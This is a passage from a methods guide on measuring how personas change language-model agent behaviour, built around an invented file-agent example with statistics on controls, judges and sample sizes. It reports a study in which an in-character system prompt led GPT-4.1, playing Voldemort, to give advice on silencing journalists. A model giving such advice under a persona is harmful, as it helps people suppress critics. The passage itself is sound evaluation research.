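Averaging the two random vectors gives a confirmation rate of 15% and an apparent effect of 19 points for the auditor vector. But vector B has left the agent unable to do most simple tasks, so its low confirmation rate is weak evidence about caution. Vector A disturbs the agent about as much as the auditor vector does, and the difference between those two vectors' confirmation rates is 13 points. Removing B after seeing its confirmation rate could bias the comparison, so the researchers should set the minimum task completion rate beforehand and apply it to the auditor vector too.

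## Measuring what the agent does rather than how it sounds

The confirmation rates in the invented file-agent example are accurate only if someone counted the confirmations correctly. If a language model counts them by reading transcripts, it may score an agent that talks like a careful auditor as careful, even if the agent deletes the same files as before. A matched control can't remove this error.

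### A new voice with the same behaviour

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built Personascope, a set of 30 test items, to measure voice and behaviour separately. GPT-4.1 judges the replies. Persona-adoption depth (PAD) combines five measures of identity, such as whether a model still claims to be Lord Voldemort when asked to step out of character. Value drift (VD) combines six measures, most of which concern harmful advice or harmful values. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Here are the results for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort:

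| Source of the persona | PAD | VD |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with a tag that switches the persona on | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| The system prompt "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| A longer system prompt that also orders the model to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The model gave Voldemort's name when asked who it was, whether the persona came from examples, fine-tuning or the longer prompt. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples refused, while the version with the longer prompt gave advice. Across three models and several personas, most combinations had a high PAD and a low VD, and none had a low PAD and a high VD.

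Of the two system prompts, the one that gave only the persona's name produced most of the voice but less than a third of the value drift. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the order to answer in character makes the agent act on the persona's values. That order is an instruction as well as part of an identity, so a study of identity alone would need to control for it.

VD is a limited measure of behaviour. It counts only drift towards harm, so a persona that made a model more careful would score near zero, as the benign persona Curie did. One of its six components also depends on voice, because a reply scores only if the model stays in character while claiming knowledge that the character couldn't have. Another is called "in-persona engagement". This overlap with voice may explain part of the association between high VD and high PAD. VD is also based only on what a model writes in chat,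 so it doesn't show whether the model would act on its own advice.

In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) found a similar split between voice and content among 17 characters that shared the same model, tools and memory configuration. They compared the advice of a sceptical character and an earnest one on two problems, a friend's weak novel and a colleague who takes credit for the user's work. The two sounded very different, but 8 of the 14 pieces of advice they gave between them were the same. Only the sceptic suggested collecting evidence before going to a manager, which fits its description. Brennan and Cheong present these as case studies rather than controlled experiments, and two prompts are too few to estimate how often personas change advice.

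Personas can also affect behaviour reliably. In *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users completed surveys, talked to chatbots and used websites and apps. The agents correctly expressed or suppressed the assigned behaviour in 366 of 400 trials (91.5%), which covered ten behavioural attributes. However, an agent that ignored its persona could pass some of the trials that required suppression. Reporting the two kinds of trial separately would show more clearly how often personas changed what the agents did.

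### Counting commands and checking the files

An agent's command log is usually a better source for measuring outcomes than its prose. For the file agent, a program could count an episode as confirmed if, before the first destructive command, the agent calls the tool for asking the user, names the file concerned and receives a reply. Writing "I must be careful with these records" wouldn't count as confirmation.

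The final state of the drive provides a separate measure. Researchers can copy the drive before each episode, mark the files that must survive, and compare the copy with the drive afterwards. This detects an agent that asks for permission, receives a refusal and deletes the file anyway. An agent that does nothing would also lose no files, so researchers should report the share of folders the agent tidied alongside the share of episodes in which it lost a marked file.

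These measures can give quite different answers. In the invented results below, only the middle row repeats earlier figures.

| Outcome | Auditor persona | Vocabulary-matched control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge model calls the agent careful | 62% | 41% | 21 points |
| The log shows a confirmation before a destructive command | 34% | 31% | 3 points |
| A file that should have survived is missing | 8% | 8% | 0 points |

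With the persona, the agent sounds much more careful and asks for confirmation slightly more often, but it loses just as many files. Researchers who used only the judge would have reported a 21-point effect on care. The last row also limits what they can claim from the extra confirmations, which didn't protect any more files, perhaps because the agent asked about the wrong ones.

Some outcomes need a judge, because a program can detect that the agent asked a question but not always whether the question described the risk clearly enough for the user to decide. Li and colleagues write that agent evaluations usually combine executable outcomes with judge models, and that the judges' scores need to be calibrated against human ratings. For the file agent, people could label a sample of questions from every condition, and the researchers could check whether the judge makes the same errors in each.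 A judge that agrees with people on 90% of all the questions could still score the auditor's questions too generously.

### When the judge responds to the persona's words

Judge models respond to cues that have nothing to do with quality. *The Silent Judge* (2025) gave judges two answers to a question, followed by a line such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." The answers stayed the same, so any change in the verdict came from the added line. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested cues about an answer's source, date and social origin, and found that judges often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue in their explanations. The shifts were especially large for creative writing. A judge's explanation of its score is therefore poor evidence of whether a persona influenced that score.

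Neither study tested persona vocabulary. Tests of whether a judge gives a neutral action a higher score when the agent describes it in a persona's words are hard to find, so researchers who rely on a judge should run their own. Four measures help:

1. **Hide the condition.** *The Severance Problem* (2026), which compared several ways of prompting a model, withheld the system prompt from its judge because seeing it could have favoured some of the conditions. The judge still received the reply, the user's profile and the scenario. File names and transcript headings can also reveal the condition.
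2. **Keep the task's rules.** Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what three judges received on seven benchmarks, and this mattered more than the choice of judge. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't received the material the answers had to respect, the answers ended up worse than the originals on instruction following and question answering. The file agent's judge therefore needs the user's request and any rule about which files to keep, but not the persona text.
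3. **Remove the persona's voice.** A program can reduce each transcript to a list of events, such as "asked about invoices.xlsx", "received yes" and "deleted invoices.xlsx". It should apply the same rules in every condition. If a language model rewrites the transcripts instead, researchers should check that the number and order of actions haven't changed.
4. **Test the judge on identical actions.** Researchers can take transcripts from the untreated agent and rewrite only the prose in the auditor's vocabulary. Any difference in the judge's scores is an error, because the actions are the same.

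The fourth measure also needs transcripts rewritten in another character's voice, to separate the effect of the auditor's vocabulary from the effect of rewriting. Suppose the judge calls the agent careful in 28% of the original transcripts, 30% of those rewritten in a gardener's voice and 43% of those rewritten in the auditor's. Rewriting adds about 2 percentage points and the auditor's vocabulary adds another 13, though the agent's behaviour is the same in all three versions. A judge with that bias shouldn't score the main experiment unless the voice is first removed from the transcripts.

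Researchers can also check whether information in the judge's prompt biases it by scoring the same transcripts with and without that information. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) did this after an audit found that the judge's prompt included the average human score for each clip, which could raise its scores. The paper compared that judge's scores with those of a judge that didn't receive the average, on the same model outputs. For the file agent, the two judges would differ only in whether they received the persona text.

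Adding a second judge model doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Berczi and colleagues rescored four versions of Voldemort with Claude Haiku 4.5, the PAD scores moved by at most 0.01, and the largest change in VD was from 0.64 to 0.58. A quirk of GPT-4.1 is therefore unlikely to explain their results. But both judges read the same Voldemort-like prose, which could have led them to make the same error.

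### Checking that the persona took hold

A manipulation check tests whether an intervention was delivered and took effect, and voice is a reasonable measure for it. If an agent given an auditor persona never sounds like an auditor or identifies itself as one, an unchanged confirmation rate may mean only that the agent did not adopt the persona. For an adapter, the voice check comes after confirming that the software loaded it.

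The persona check and the outcome measure have to use different evidence. If the judge's rubric for "acts like a cautious auditor" includes asking for confirmation, a high score doesn't help explain why the agent asked more often, because both measures partly count the same behavior. A better check would be to ask the agent about its role in a separate run, or to have raters identify its character from messages that contain no requests for confirmation.

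The control conditions need the same check. Ji and colleagues scored style only in the runs with a persona, since they defined it relative to the assigned character. Most models scored relatively high on register and consistency, but scores for embodying the persona were generally lower. Without scores from runs with no persona, we can't tell how much of either result came from the persona, because a model may sound fairly expert by default. The file agent's researchers could also rate the untreated and filler transcripts against the auditor's description.

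Leading questions can also make a persona seem stronger than it is. On one Personascope item, about the persona's relation to the default assistant, the version fine-tuned with a tag scored 0.80 with a leading question and 0.00 with an open one. An open question such as "Who are you?" is therefore a better check than a leading one such as "As an auditor, how do you see your work?"

A persona that passes the check in chat may not last when the model works as an agent. One informal test used publicly released adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, trained to give each model a character such as sarcastic, remorseful or poetic. The researchers used a classifier trained on chat replies to guess the character from ordinary chat replies and from emails that the same adapted models wrote and sent through a tool after several steps as an agent.

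They measured the classifier's success by F1, which combines precision and recall. For the sarcastic character, precision P is the share of texts labelled sarcastic that really came from the sarcastic adapter. Recall R is the share of that adapter's texts that the classifier labelled sarcastic. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the sarcastic adapter writes 100 emails. The classifier labels 60 emails as sarcastic, and 30 of those labels are correct. Precision is 30/60 = 0.5, recall is 30/100 = 0.3, and F1 is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The test averaged F1 over the characters, which gives the macro-F1. With 11 possible labels, guessing would score about 0.09.

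Macro-F1 in chat was 0.94 for Llama, 0.91 for Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen, but in emails it was between 0.29 and 0.55. The models without adapters scored near chance on emails, so training left some recognisable character in the emails, but much less than in chat.

Part of the fall may come from the classifier, which had learned to recognise the characters from chat replies and might miss sarcasm in an email. The cause could also be the email format rather than the agent's work, since people expect emails to be plainer than chat. Asking the same adapters to write emails in an ordinary chat and having people rate both kinds of text would help separate these explanations. The test measured how the emails sounded, not whether the remorseful or impulsive adapters made different tool calls.

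The manipulation check for the file agent should use the messages the agent writes during episodes. If the persona is clear in chat but missing from those messages, a null result provides little evidence about how an auditor's character affects file handling.

Passing a check doesn't show that the description controls the agent's choices. In one experiment in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, models chose between two investment funds for users described in the prompt as having no colour preference. Switching a user from low to high risk tolerance made the models choose the volatile fund 95.0 percentage points more often when its brochure had a vivid colour label and the other fund's had a muted one. With the labels swapped, the increase was 69.5 points.

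These are averages over five models, two of which showed little or no such difference. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B showed a large one, even though they correctly reported the user's neutrality about colour at least 97% of the time. Testing only whether the models could repeat the description would have missed the problem.

### When the baseline leaves no room

A persona can't lower a rate that is already zero or raise one that is already 100%. These limits, called floor and ceiling effects, can make a persona look inactive.

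*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* contains a clear example of a floor effect. Eight models each answered 30 questions on behalf of a user with a baseline profile, choosing between a safe and a risky option. They chose the safe option all 240 times. Adding a risk-seeking description raised the share of risky choices by an average of 59 percentage points. Adding a cautious description could not lower the share because it was already zero.

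The baseline profile already described a user who "prefers low-risk, safe options" and is careful about safety, so the cautious description repeated what was there. In a follow-up with six open-weight models, the researchers deleted those two clauses. The cautious description then had a stronger effect on risk choices in all six, by 0.3 to 23.3 points. It also lowered the share of vivid colour choices by 10 to 46 points. A floor effect had hidden this side effect with the original profile, where the description changed that share by at most 2 points.

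An effect can also shrink well before a rate reaches its limit. Suppose a persona doubles the odds of asking for confirmation, where the odds are the chance of asking divided by the chance of not asking. If p is the rate without the persona, the new rate is

2p / (1 − p + 2p)

| Rate without the persona | Rate with the persona | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 points |
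| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 points |

Doubling the odds raises a baseline of 20% by 13.3 points but a baseline of 95% by only 2.4 points. Comparing the auditor persona's effect in percentage points across two models could therefore suggest that one responds more strongly to personas when only their baselines differ.

An average baseline rate can hide differences between tasks. A baseline of 50% might mean that the agent asks for confirmation in about half the episodes of every task, or that it always asks in half the tasks and never asks in the others. In the second case, a persona meant to increase confirmations cannot raise the rate in half the tasks and may be too weak to raise it in the rest. Researchers should measure the baseline rate for each task in a pilot and choose tasks with intermediate rates before running the persona. They then need fresh baseline runs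 for the experiment itself, since some tasks will have had intermediate rates in the pilot by chance.

### Outcomes that should stay the same

A negative-control outcome is one that the intervention should not change. If it does change, the two conditions differ in some unintended way that could also have affected the main outcome.

Lin and colleagues borrowed a method from epidemiology, negative-control outcomes, when they asked their simulated users about race and citizenship. They say a good negative control must be unaffected by the intervention in a real experiment and sensitive to the hidden differences that concern the researchers. A user's race meets the first requirement, but whether it meets the second depends on the model. For some models, answers about race and other demographic traits hardly differed between conditions, while the estimated effect of the intervention kept changing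 as the researchers specified more about the users. A negative control that barely changes is therefore only weak evidence that nothing else changed.

They measured the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of answer shares:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(answer | condition 1) − P(answer | condition 2)|

Suppose researchers ask the file agent the earlier question about backups. With the auditor persona, the answers are 60% yes, 25% no and 15% unsure. With the control, they are 40%, 35% and 25%. The distance is ½(20 + 10 + 10) = 20 points, so the two prompts seem to imply different companies.

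The distance between the two sets of answers can't be negative, so random variation alone tends to make it positive. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no in both conditions, two batches of 30 answers will differ by about 10 percentage points on average. Researchers can estimate how large the distance would be by chance by shuffling the condition labels many times and recomputing it. Refusals can make the distance too small. If an agent declines to answer in nearly every run, the two sets of answers will look alike whatever the prompts imply.

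Lin and colleagues tried to reduce the differences by adding details to the users' descriptions. Generic details such as region and income at first made the differences larger in several models, while details closely related to the experiment tended to reduce them. A longer, more detailed control persona may therefore not be a better match.

Lin and colleagues kept the persona the same in both conditions, but *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* varied it. Its negative controls were 16 everyday choices of style, such as between a vivid and a plain phone wallpaper. The risk-seeking description moved these choices towards the bolder option in all eight models, by 43 points on average. A researcher who saw only the risk questions might have concluded that the description changed only the user's attitude to risk.

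Harmless actions can serve as negative controls too. Listing a folder can't destroy data, so an agent that is careful specifically about losing files has no reason to ask before doing it. Suppose the auditor persona asks before 12% of these harmless commands and the vocabulary-matched control asks before 9%. That 3-point difference is the same as the one for destructive commands (34% against 31%), so the identity seems to make the agent ask more often in general, and the results don't support a claim about protecting files. If both rates for harmless commands were 9%, the 3-point difference would be specific to destructive ones.

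Whether listing a folder is a suitable negative control depends on the claim. A generally hesitant character might well ask before doing anything, so in a study of hesitancy, asking before listing a folder would be part of the effect. If the agent never asks before listing a folder under any prompt, two rates of 0% are weak evidence that the persona's effect is specific to destructive commands, because the test may be too insensitive to detect a broader effect.

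## Analysing the difference between intervention and control

A matched control is useful only if the analysis compares it directly with the persona. If the analysis instead tests each against the untreated baseline, it may find a significant effect for the persona but not for the control. That doesn't show that the two effects differ, so it isn't enough to credit the persona's effect to its identity.

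Suppose the researchers run a pilot of the invented file agent with 100 episodes per condition and get the same rates as before: 20% untreated, 31% with the vocabulary-matched text and 34% with the persona.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona − untreated | 14 | 1.8 to 26.2 | 0.024 |
| Vocabulary-matched − untreated | 11 | −1.0 to 23.0 | 0.072 |
| Persona − vocabulary-matched | 3 | −10.0 to 16.0 | 0.65 |

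The first two effects are 14 and 11 points. The first passes the usual 0.05 threshold and the second misses it, but this doesn't establish that the persona works and its words alone don't. Only the last row tests whether the two effects differ, and its result is compatible with a large difference in either direction.

The same mistake is easy to make when comparing models. Ji and colleagues scored replies from 1 to 5 on avoiding unsupported specific claims. Adding a role lowered this score by 0.042 in Llama-3.3-70B (p = 0.027) and by 0.033 in Qwen3.5-397B (p = 0.103), so only the drop in Llama was significant. The two drops differ by just 0.009, and the paper doesn't claim that roles make only Llama less reliable. That claim would need a test of the difference between the models.

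### Intervals for the file agent

Now suppose the researchers run 400 independent episodes per condition. If the two conditions have rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where n is the number of episodes in each. For the persona and the untreated baseline, this is √(0.34 × 0.66/400 + 0.20 × 0.80/400) = 0.031, or 3.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, so it runs from 7.9 to 20.1 points. The prompt as a whole clearly makes the agent ask more often.

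The difference between the persona and the vocabulary-matched control has a standard error of 3.3 points and an interval from −3.5 to 9.5. The identity might therefore account for more than half of the 14-point total, or for none of it.

The number of episodes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 0.05 level is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

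Detecting the 3-point difference between 34% and 31% requires about 3,800 episodes per condition, while detecting the 14-point difference from the untreated baseline requires only about 150. A sample size chosen to detect the total effect will usually be far too small to test the effect of the identity.

Testing several contrasts widens the intervals further. With three contrasts, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by three, and the interval for the identity becomes −4.9 to 10.9 points. Researchers can avoid this by naming one main contrast before they run the experiment and treating the others as supporting evidence.

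### When a difference is too small to matter

To show that the identity's effect is negligible, the researchers need an equivalence test, because an interval that includes zero doesn't rule out an effect. They have to decide in advance how small counts as negligible. If they choose a margin of 5 points, they run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the true difference is 5 points or more, and the other against the possibility that it is −5 points or less. If both tests are significant at the 0.05 level, the difference is equivalent to zero within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and 5.

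With 400 episodes per condition, the 90% interval runs from −2.4 to 8.4, so the test doesn't show equivalence. The experiment was too small to tell whether the identity effect remains when compared with the control.

With 3,800 episodes and the same rates, the 95% interval would run from 0.9 to 5.1 points and the 90% interval from 1.2 to 4.8. The difference would then be both statistically significant and equivalent to zero within the margin, meaning that the identity would have an effect, but one smaller than the researchers had decided to care about.

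Showing that two conditions are equivalent can take even more data than detecting a difference between them. If the true difference is zero, about 1,500 episodes per condition give an 80% chance of showing that it lies within 5 points. If the true difference is 3 points, the same chance requires about 6,800 episodes per condition, because the difference is only 2 points from the limit.

The margin also has to be small relative to the effect being explained. A 5-point margin is over a third of the 14-point total effect, so an identity that accounted for a third of the effect could still count as negligible. A 2-point margin would be more convincing, but it would require about 9,400 episodes per condition even if the true difference were zero.

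*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* shows how much the interpretation of a bound depends on the benefit at stake. The researchers measured how later training changed persona effects in seven pairs of models, each consisting of one model before and after that training. They then tested, across 42 combinations, whether the pattern of changes in one pair helped predict the changes in another. One point on their scale is 1% of the total squared size of the effects being predicted.

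The more flexible of the two methods for borrowing a pattern improved on a simple baseline by a median of 0.03 points. None of the 42 results was significant, and the upper bound, corrected for multiple comparisons, was below 1 point in 39 of them. The researchers chose 1 point beforehand as a reference size, but they warn that nobody has validated it as a threshold for practical use.

A bound of 1 point is informative for OLMo-3. Learning the pattern from that model's own data improved predictions by 3.10 points, so a borrowed pattern that adds less than 1 point provides less than a third of that benefit. For Qwen3, the model's own data improved predictions by only 0.87 points, so a borrowed pattern could provide all of that benefit and still add less than 1 point.

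### Running the same tasks in both conditions

The calculations for the file agent assume 400 independent episodes per condition, such as 400 different folders to tidy. Many agent studies have fewer tasks and run each one several times. Suppose each condition has 40 tasks, each run ten times. Some folders look riskier than others, so the confirmation rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The average rates are still 34% and 31%.

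| Design, with 400 episodes per condition | 95% interval for the 3-point difference |
|---|---|
| 400 unrelated tasks in each condition | −3.5 to 9.5 |
| 40 tasks for the persona and 40 others for the control | −11 to 17 |
| The same 40 tasks, with a similar effect on each | −2 to 8 |
| The same 40 tasks, with an effect that varies between them | −5 to 11 |

The second design is the worst because one condition may get riskier folders by chance, and extra runs of the same folders don't correct this. The third and fourth designs remove the problem by pairing. For each task, the researchers subtract the control's rate from the persona's, then average the 40 differences. The standard error is s/√40, where s is the standard deviation of those differences. In the third row, s is 16 points, about what chance alone would produce with ten runs per task. In the fourth row, s is 25 points because the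 persona makes the agent ask more often about some folders and less often about others.

More runs would help only a little in the fourth design. If the observed standard deviation is 25 points and chance alone would produce one of 16, the persona's effect varies across tasks with a standard deviation of √(25² − 16²), or about 19 points. Even with unlimited runs of these 40 tasks, the interval would extend about 6 points either side of the estimate. Extra runs make the estimate for these 40 tasks more precise, but a claim about tidying folders in general also needs more folders.

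This affects how best to use a fixed budget. With s at 25 points and ten runs per task, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes about 545 tasks, or 5,450 episodes per condition. With one run per task, it takes about 2,600 tasks but only 2,600 episodes per condition. If new tasks are easy to write, it is usually better to run many tasks once than a few tasks many times.

Pairing applies to whole episodes, not to the steps within them. Ji and colleagues gave both conditions the same first request and the same simulated user, but the user's later messages depended on the model's replies. They therefore describe the later turns as comparing two diverging conversations, without a fixed history. Similarly, the file agent's twelfth command with the persona may follow quite different events from its twelfth command without it.

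### Runs, tasks, wordings and seeds

Each kind of repetition supports a different generalisation:

| What the researchers repeat | What the interval then covers |
|---|---|
| Runs of a task | Chance in the replies the model happens to write |
| Tasks | Other tasks of the same kind |
| Wordings of the persona and the control | Other descriptions of the same character |
| Training seeds | Other adapters trained with the same recipe |

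Even ten thousand episodes with one wording do not show how another wording would perform, and the difference can be large. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize* measured persona effects with one prompt template in six models and used them to predict the effects of the same attributes in a reworded template. The original measurements, used unchanged, accounted for 69% to 81% of the squared size of the new effects in five models, but only 28% in Qwen3. Multiplying all the original effects by one number raised Qwen3's figure to 81%, so the new wording mainly changed the overall strength of the effects in that model.

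Training seeds matter in the same way for adapters. In the earlier invented example, three pairs of adapters trained with matching seeds gave differences of 7, 8 and 9 points. The 95% interval for the mean difference runs from 5.5 to 10.5. If the researchers ignore the pairing, it runs from 1.6 to 14.4. Both intervals rest on very few adapters, and the paired one could be too narrow if the three differences are similar only by chance. Running more episodes with the same six adapters wouldn't make up for having so few.

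*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* reports two sets of intervals, one for claims about a single fitted result and one for claims about the procedure that produced it. The first set keeps the fitted pattern fixed and resamples only the test questions. On these intervals, the pattern improved predictions significantly in five of the seven model pairs. The second set also resamples the questions used for fitting and repeats the fit each time, which left the improvement significant in only two pairs. For Qwen3, the interval widened from [0.12, 1.68] points to [−0.39, 1.81]. An adapter study with one seed can support claims only about the adapter it trained, not about the training procedure.

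Counting related measurements as independent makes results look more certain than they are. Ji and colleagues analysed about 33,000 checks of whether a reply met an explicit constraint, such as a word limit. These seem to come from only about 1,340 tasks, since eight models attempted each task with and without a role, and some tasks had several constraints. This hardly matters for their result because the effect was so large, with the odds of meeting a constraint about an eighth as high with a role as without. For a 3-point effect, treating 33,000 related checks as independent could easily make noise look statistically significant.

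### A model with terms for each source of variation

A mixed model handles several kinds of repetition at once. It estimates the average effect of the persona along with how much the results vary between tasks, wordings and seeds. For the file agent, let p be the probability that an episode includes a confirmation, and let x be 1 for the persona and 0 for the matched control. One suitable model is

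log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x + (aₜ + bₜx) + wₖ + (sⱼ + cⱼx)

The terms are as follows:

- β₀ is the typical level with the control, and β₁ is the persona's average effect, which is the quantity to test.
- aₜ is how readily the agent asks for confirmation in task t, and bₜ is how far the persona's effect in that task differs from the average.
- wₖ is the effect of wording k. Each wording belongs to either the persona or the control, so this term doesn't need a separate effect for each condition.
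- sⱼ and cⱼ do for training seed j what aₜ and bₜ do for a task. A study that only changes the prompt doesn't need them.

The model treats the a, b, w, s and c terms as random draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero, and estimates the standard deviation of each distribution. Leaving out bₜ assumes that the persona changes the log odds by the same amount on every task. If the effect varies between tasks, the interval will be too narrow. This assumption is the difference between the third and fourth designs in the earlier table.

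If the study has only one persona text and one control text, the model can't estimate wₖ, because the wording changes only when the condition does. β₁ then includes any effects peculiar to those two texts. With two or three wordings or seeds, the model can fit the terms but will estimate their variance poorly.

β₁ is in log odds, which are hard to interpret. The difference between 31% and 34% corresponds to about 0.14. To report the effect in percentage points, the researchers can use the fitted model to predict the rate for every task with x set to 1 and then to 0, and average the differences.

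A simpler way to handle the same problem is to average the data up to the level of the claim, as with the 40 task differences. Another is to resample whole tasks many times, keeping all the conditions and runs of a task together, and see how much the estimated effect varies. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize* resamples its questions in this way.

### Reply length as part of the effect

Personas usually produce longer replies, even when the prompts match in length. Reply length is usually a mediator, meaning a step through which the persona affects the outcome, so correcting for it removes part of the persona's effect. The persona leads the model to write more, and the longer reply has room for more expert detail and more mistakes.

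Ji and colleagues compared two methods of adjustment in four Qwen models, which had the largest increases in length. The first keeps only the tasks where the reply with a role was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the reply without one. The second uses every task and fits a regression:

difference in score = β + γ × (difference in log length) + error

Here β estimates the role's effect when the two replies are equally long. All the scores run from 1 to 5.

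| Effect of adding a role on | All tasks | Replies of similar length | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | 0.965 | 0.459 | 0.357 |
| Complete, usable output | 0.687 | 0.225 | 0.205 |
| Correctness | 0.373 | 0.305 | 0.126 |
| Consistency across turns | 0.333 | 0.329 | 0.121 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.06 | 0.05 | −0.009 |

Expert depth keeps roughly 40% to 50% of its effect under either method, so longer replies can't easily explain all of it. For consistency across turns, 99% of the effect remains among replies of similar length, but only 36% remains in the regression. Comparing replies of similar length may select unusual tasks, because it drops every task where the role changed the length substantially. The regression keeps all the tasks but assumes a linear relationship with log length.

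Adjusting for the length of the first reply barely changed the role's odds ratio for compliance with explicit constraints, which went from 0.124 to 0.127.

### How adjusting for length can mislead

Adjusting for reply length can do worse than remove part of the persona's effect, because researchers assign the persona but not the length. Suppose that in half of all episodes the file agent happens to notice something unusual, such as a file named "signed contract", which makes it write more and ask for confirmation more often. The persona also makes the agent write more, and separately raises the confirmation rate by 3 points.

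| | Nothing unusual noticed | Something unusual noticed | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary-matched control | 21%, short replies | 41%, long replies | 31% |
| Persona | 24%, long replies | 44%, very long replies | 34% |

The persona adds 3 points in each column, and reply length itself has no effect on confirmation. But if the researchers compare only episodes with long replies, they compare the persona's ordinary episodes with the control's unusual ones. The difference is 24 − 41 = −17 points, so the persona appears to make the agent much less careful.

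Pairing by task doesn't prevent this, since the agent may notice the file in one run and miss it in the next. Recording whether it noticed the file would help, but researchers can rarely record everything that affects both length and behaviour.

### An effect that almost vanished at matched length

*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) provides a case where matching on length seemed to remove an effect, though it didn't test agent personas. The researchers had language models write short case descriptions of 500 fictional patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, and varied how much information the prompt contained. The shortest prompt gave only facts such as age, occupation and type of trauma. The full prompt added statements about the patient's symptoms and a formulation, a map of how the patient's thoughts, memories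 and habits maintain the disorder.

A judge model recorded which of five psychological components each description included. For the patient's sense of current threat, the full prompt's effect was 0.27 across all descriptions but only 0.03 when the researchers compared descriptions of nearly equal length (median difference 16 words). Other effects remained large at matched length, including 0.72 for unhelpful coping strategies and 0.53 for negative beliefs.

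Oren and colleagues call this mediation rather than confounding. They argue that when the formulation specifies a sense of threat, the model writes more about threat, so the extra words are the effect. The argument is reasonable in principle, but their figures only partly support it. Descriptions written with the symptom statements and no formulation averaged 750 words, compared with 753 for the full prompt and 682 for the shortest prompt. The formulation added almost no length, so most of the extra words must have come from the symptom statements or the checking process that both longer prompts used.

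The fall from 0.27 to 0.03 also exaggerates the role of length. Both figures are d_z, the average paired difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The first averages over ten models for each patient, while the second uses single pairs of descriptions. Averaging reduces noise, which makes d_z larger even if the difference stays the same. For the file agent, a 3-point difference has a d_z of 3/16 = 0.19 with ten runs per task, and about 0.59 with a hundred.

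A regression on the same descriptions avoids this problem because it uses the original units. Before adjusting for length, the full prompt made the judge 7.3 percentage points more likely to find a sense of threat. After adjusting, the increase was 2.5 points, about a third of the original effect.

The choice of rater mattered more than either adjustment. In a sample of 330 descriptions, two clinical experts found a sense of threat in 86% of those written with the full prompt and 19% of those written with the shortest, a d_z of 1.58. The judge model's ratings showed a much smaller effect, even before any adjustment. The length analysis used only those ratings, so it can't show how much of the difference in the experts' ratings was due to length.

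### Setting the length instead of adjusting for it

The results should report the total effect first, with length left free, because that is the effect users would experience. Researchers who also want to know whether the persona works at a fixed length can set the length themselves. For the file agent, they could add "Keep each message under 50 words" to both the persona and the control prompts, and run these alongside the versions without a limit. They would assign the limit at random, as they do the persona, so that the comparison doesn't select unusual episodes.

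If the persona adds 3 points without the limit and 1 point with it, much of its effect would seem to depend on longer messages, although the limit might also change the agent in other ways. The researchers would need to check that the agent obeys the limit equally well in both conditions, since Ji and colleagues found that adding a role made all eight models worse at following instructions of this kind. They should also analyse every episode, including those that break the limit, because dropping those would bring back the selection the design is meant to avoid.

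## Reporting the controls and judging a published claim

Readers can't judge what the invented file agent's 34% confirmation rate shows unless the paper reports which controls the researchers ran, how closely those controls matched the persona, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing any results.

### What to publish

The table lists what a paper should include, with invented entries for the file agent's prompt experiment.

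| Publish | Entry for the file agent |
|---|---|
| Every prompt in full, or every training set | The persona and all its controls, exactly as the model received them |
| The features each control matches, and the gaps left | The vocabulary-matched text has 55 words, like the persona, and 14 of its 17 content words. "You" appears once instead of seven times. |
| How and when the researchers chose the controls | They wrote three rewrites and dropped one that raters found odd, before running any episodes |
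| Every condition they ran | All those in the results, plus a shuffled text that they abandoned after a pilot |
| Raw counts | Confirmations in 400 episodes: 80 untreated, 92 with filler, 124 with the vocabulary-matched text, 136 with the persona |
| Direct contrasts with intervals | Persona minus vocabulary-matched: 3 points (−3.5 to 9.5) |
| Model version, settings, dates and seeds | The full version name, provider, temperature, tools, and first and last day of testing. For an adapter, also the recipe and the result for each training seed. |
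| Manipulation checks, including failed ones | Raters recognised an auditor in 70% of persona transcripts and 15% of control transcripts |

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends keeping the full prompts exactly as sent and the output before any parsing. A reader with the file agent's raw logs could recount the confirmations under a different rule.

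*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) says it is unrealistic to ask researchers for every prompt they tried, but that they should explain how they arrived at the final prompt, what they changed during testing and how the changes affected the output. That may be enough for early drafts of a persona, but a paper should print every control text the researchers tested, because the choice between them can decide the result. With the three fillers that gave uneven rates earlier, the persona would appear to add 13, 11 or 2 points, depending on which filler was the control.

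A model that scores transcripts needs the same documentation as the agent. Researchers using GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural research, complete the relevant items separately for each purpose a model serves, such as being studied or evaluating output. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces the checklist.

### Why a version name isn't enough

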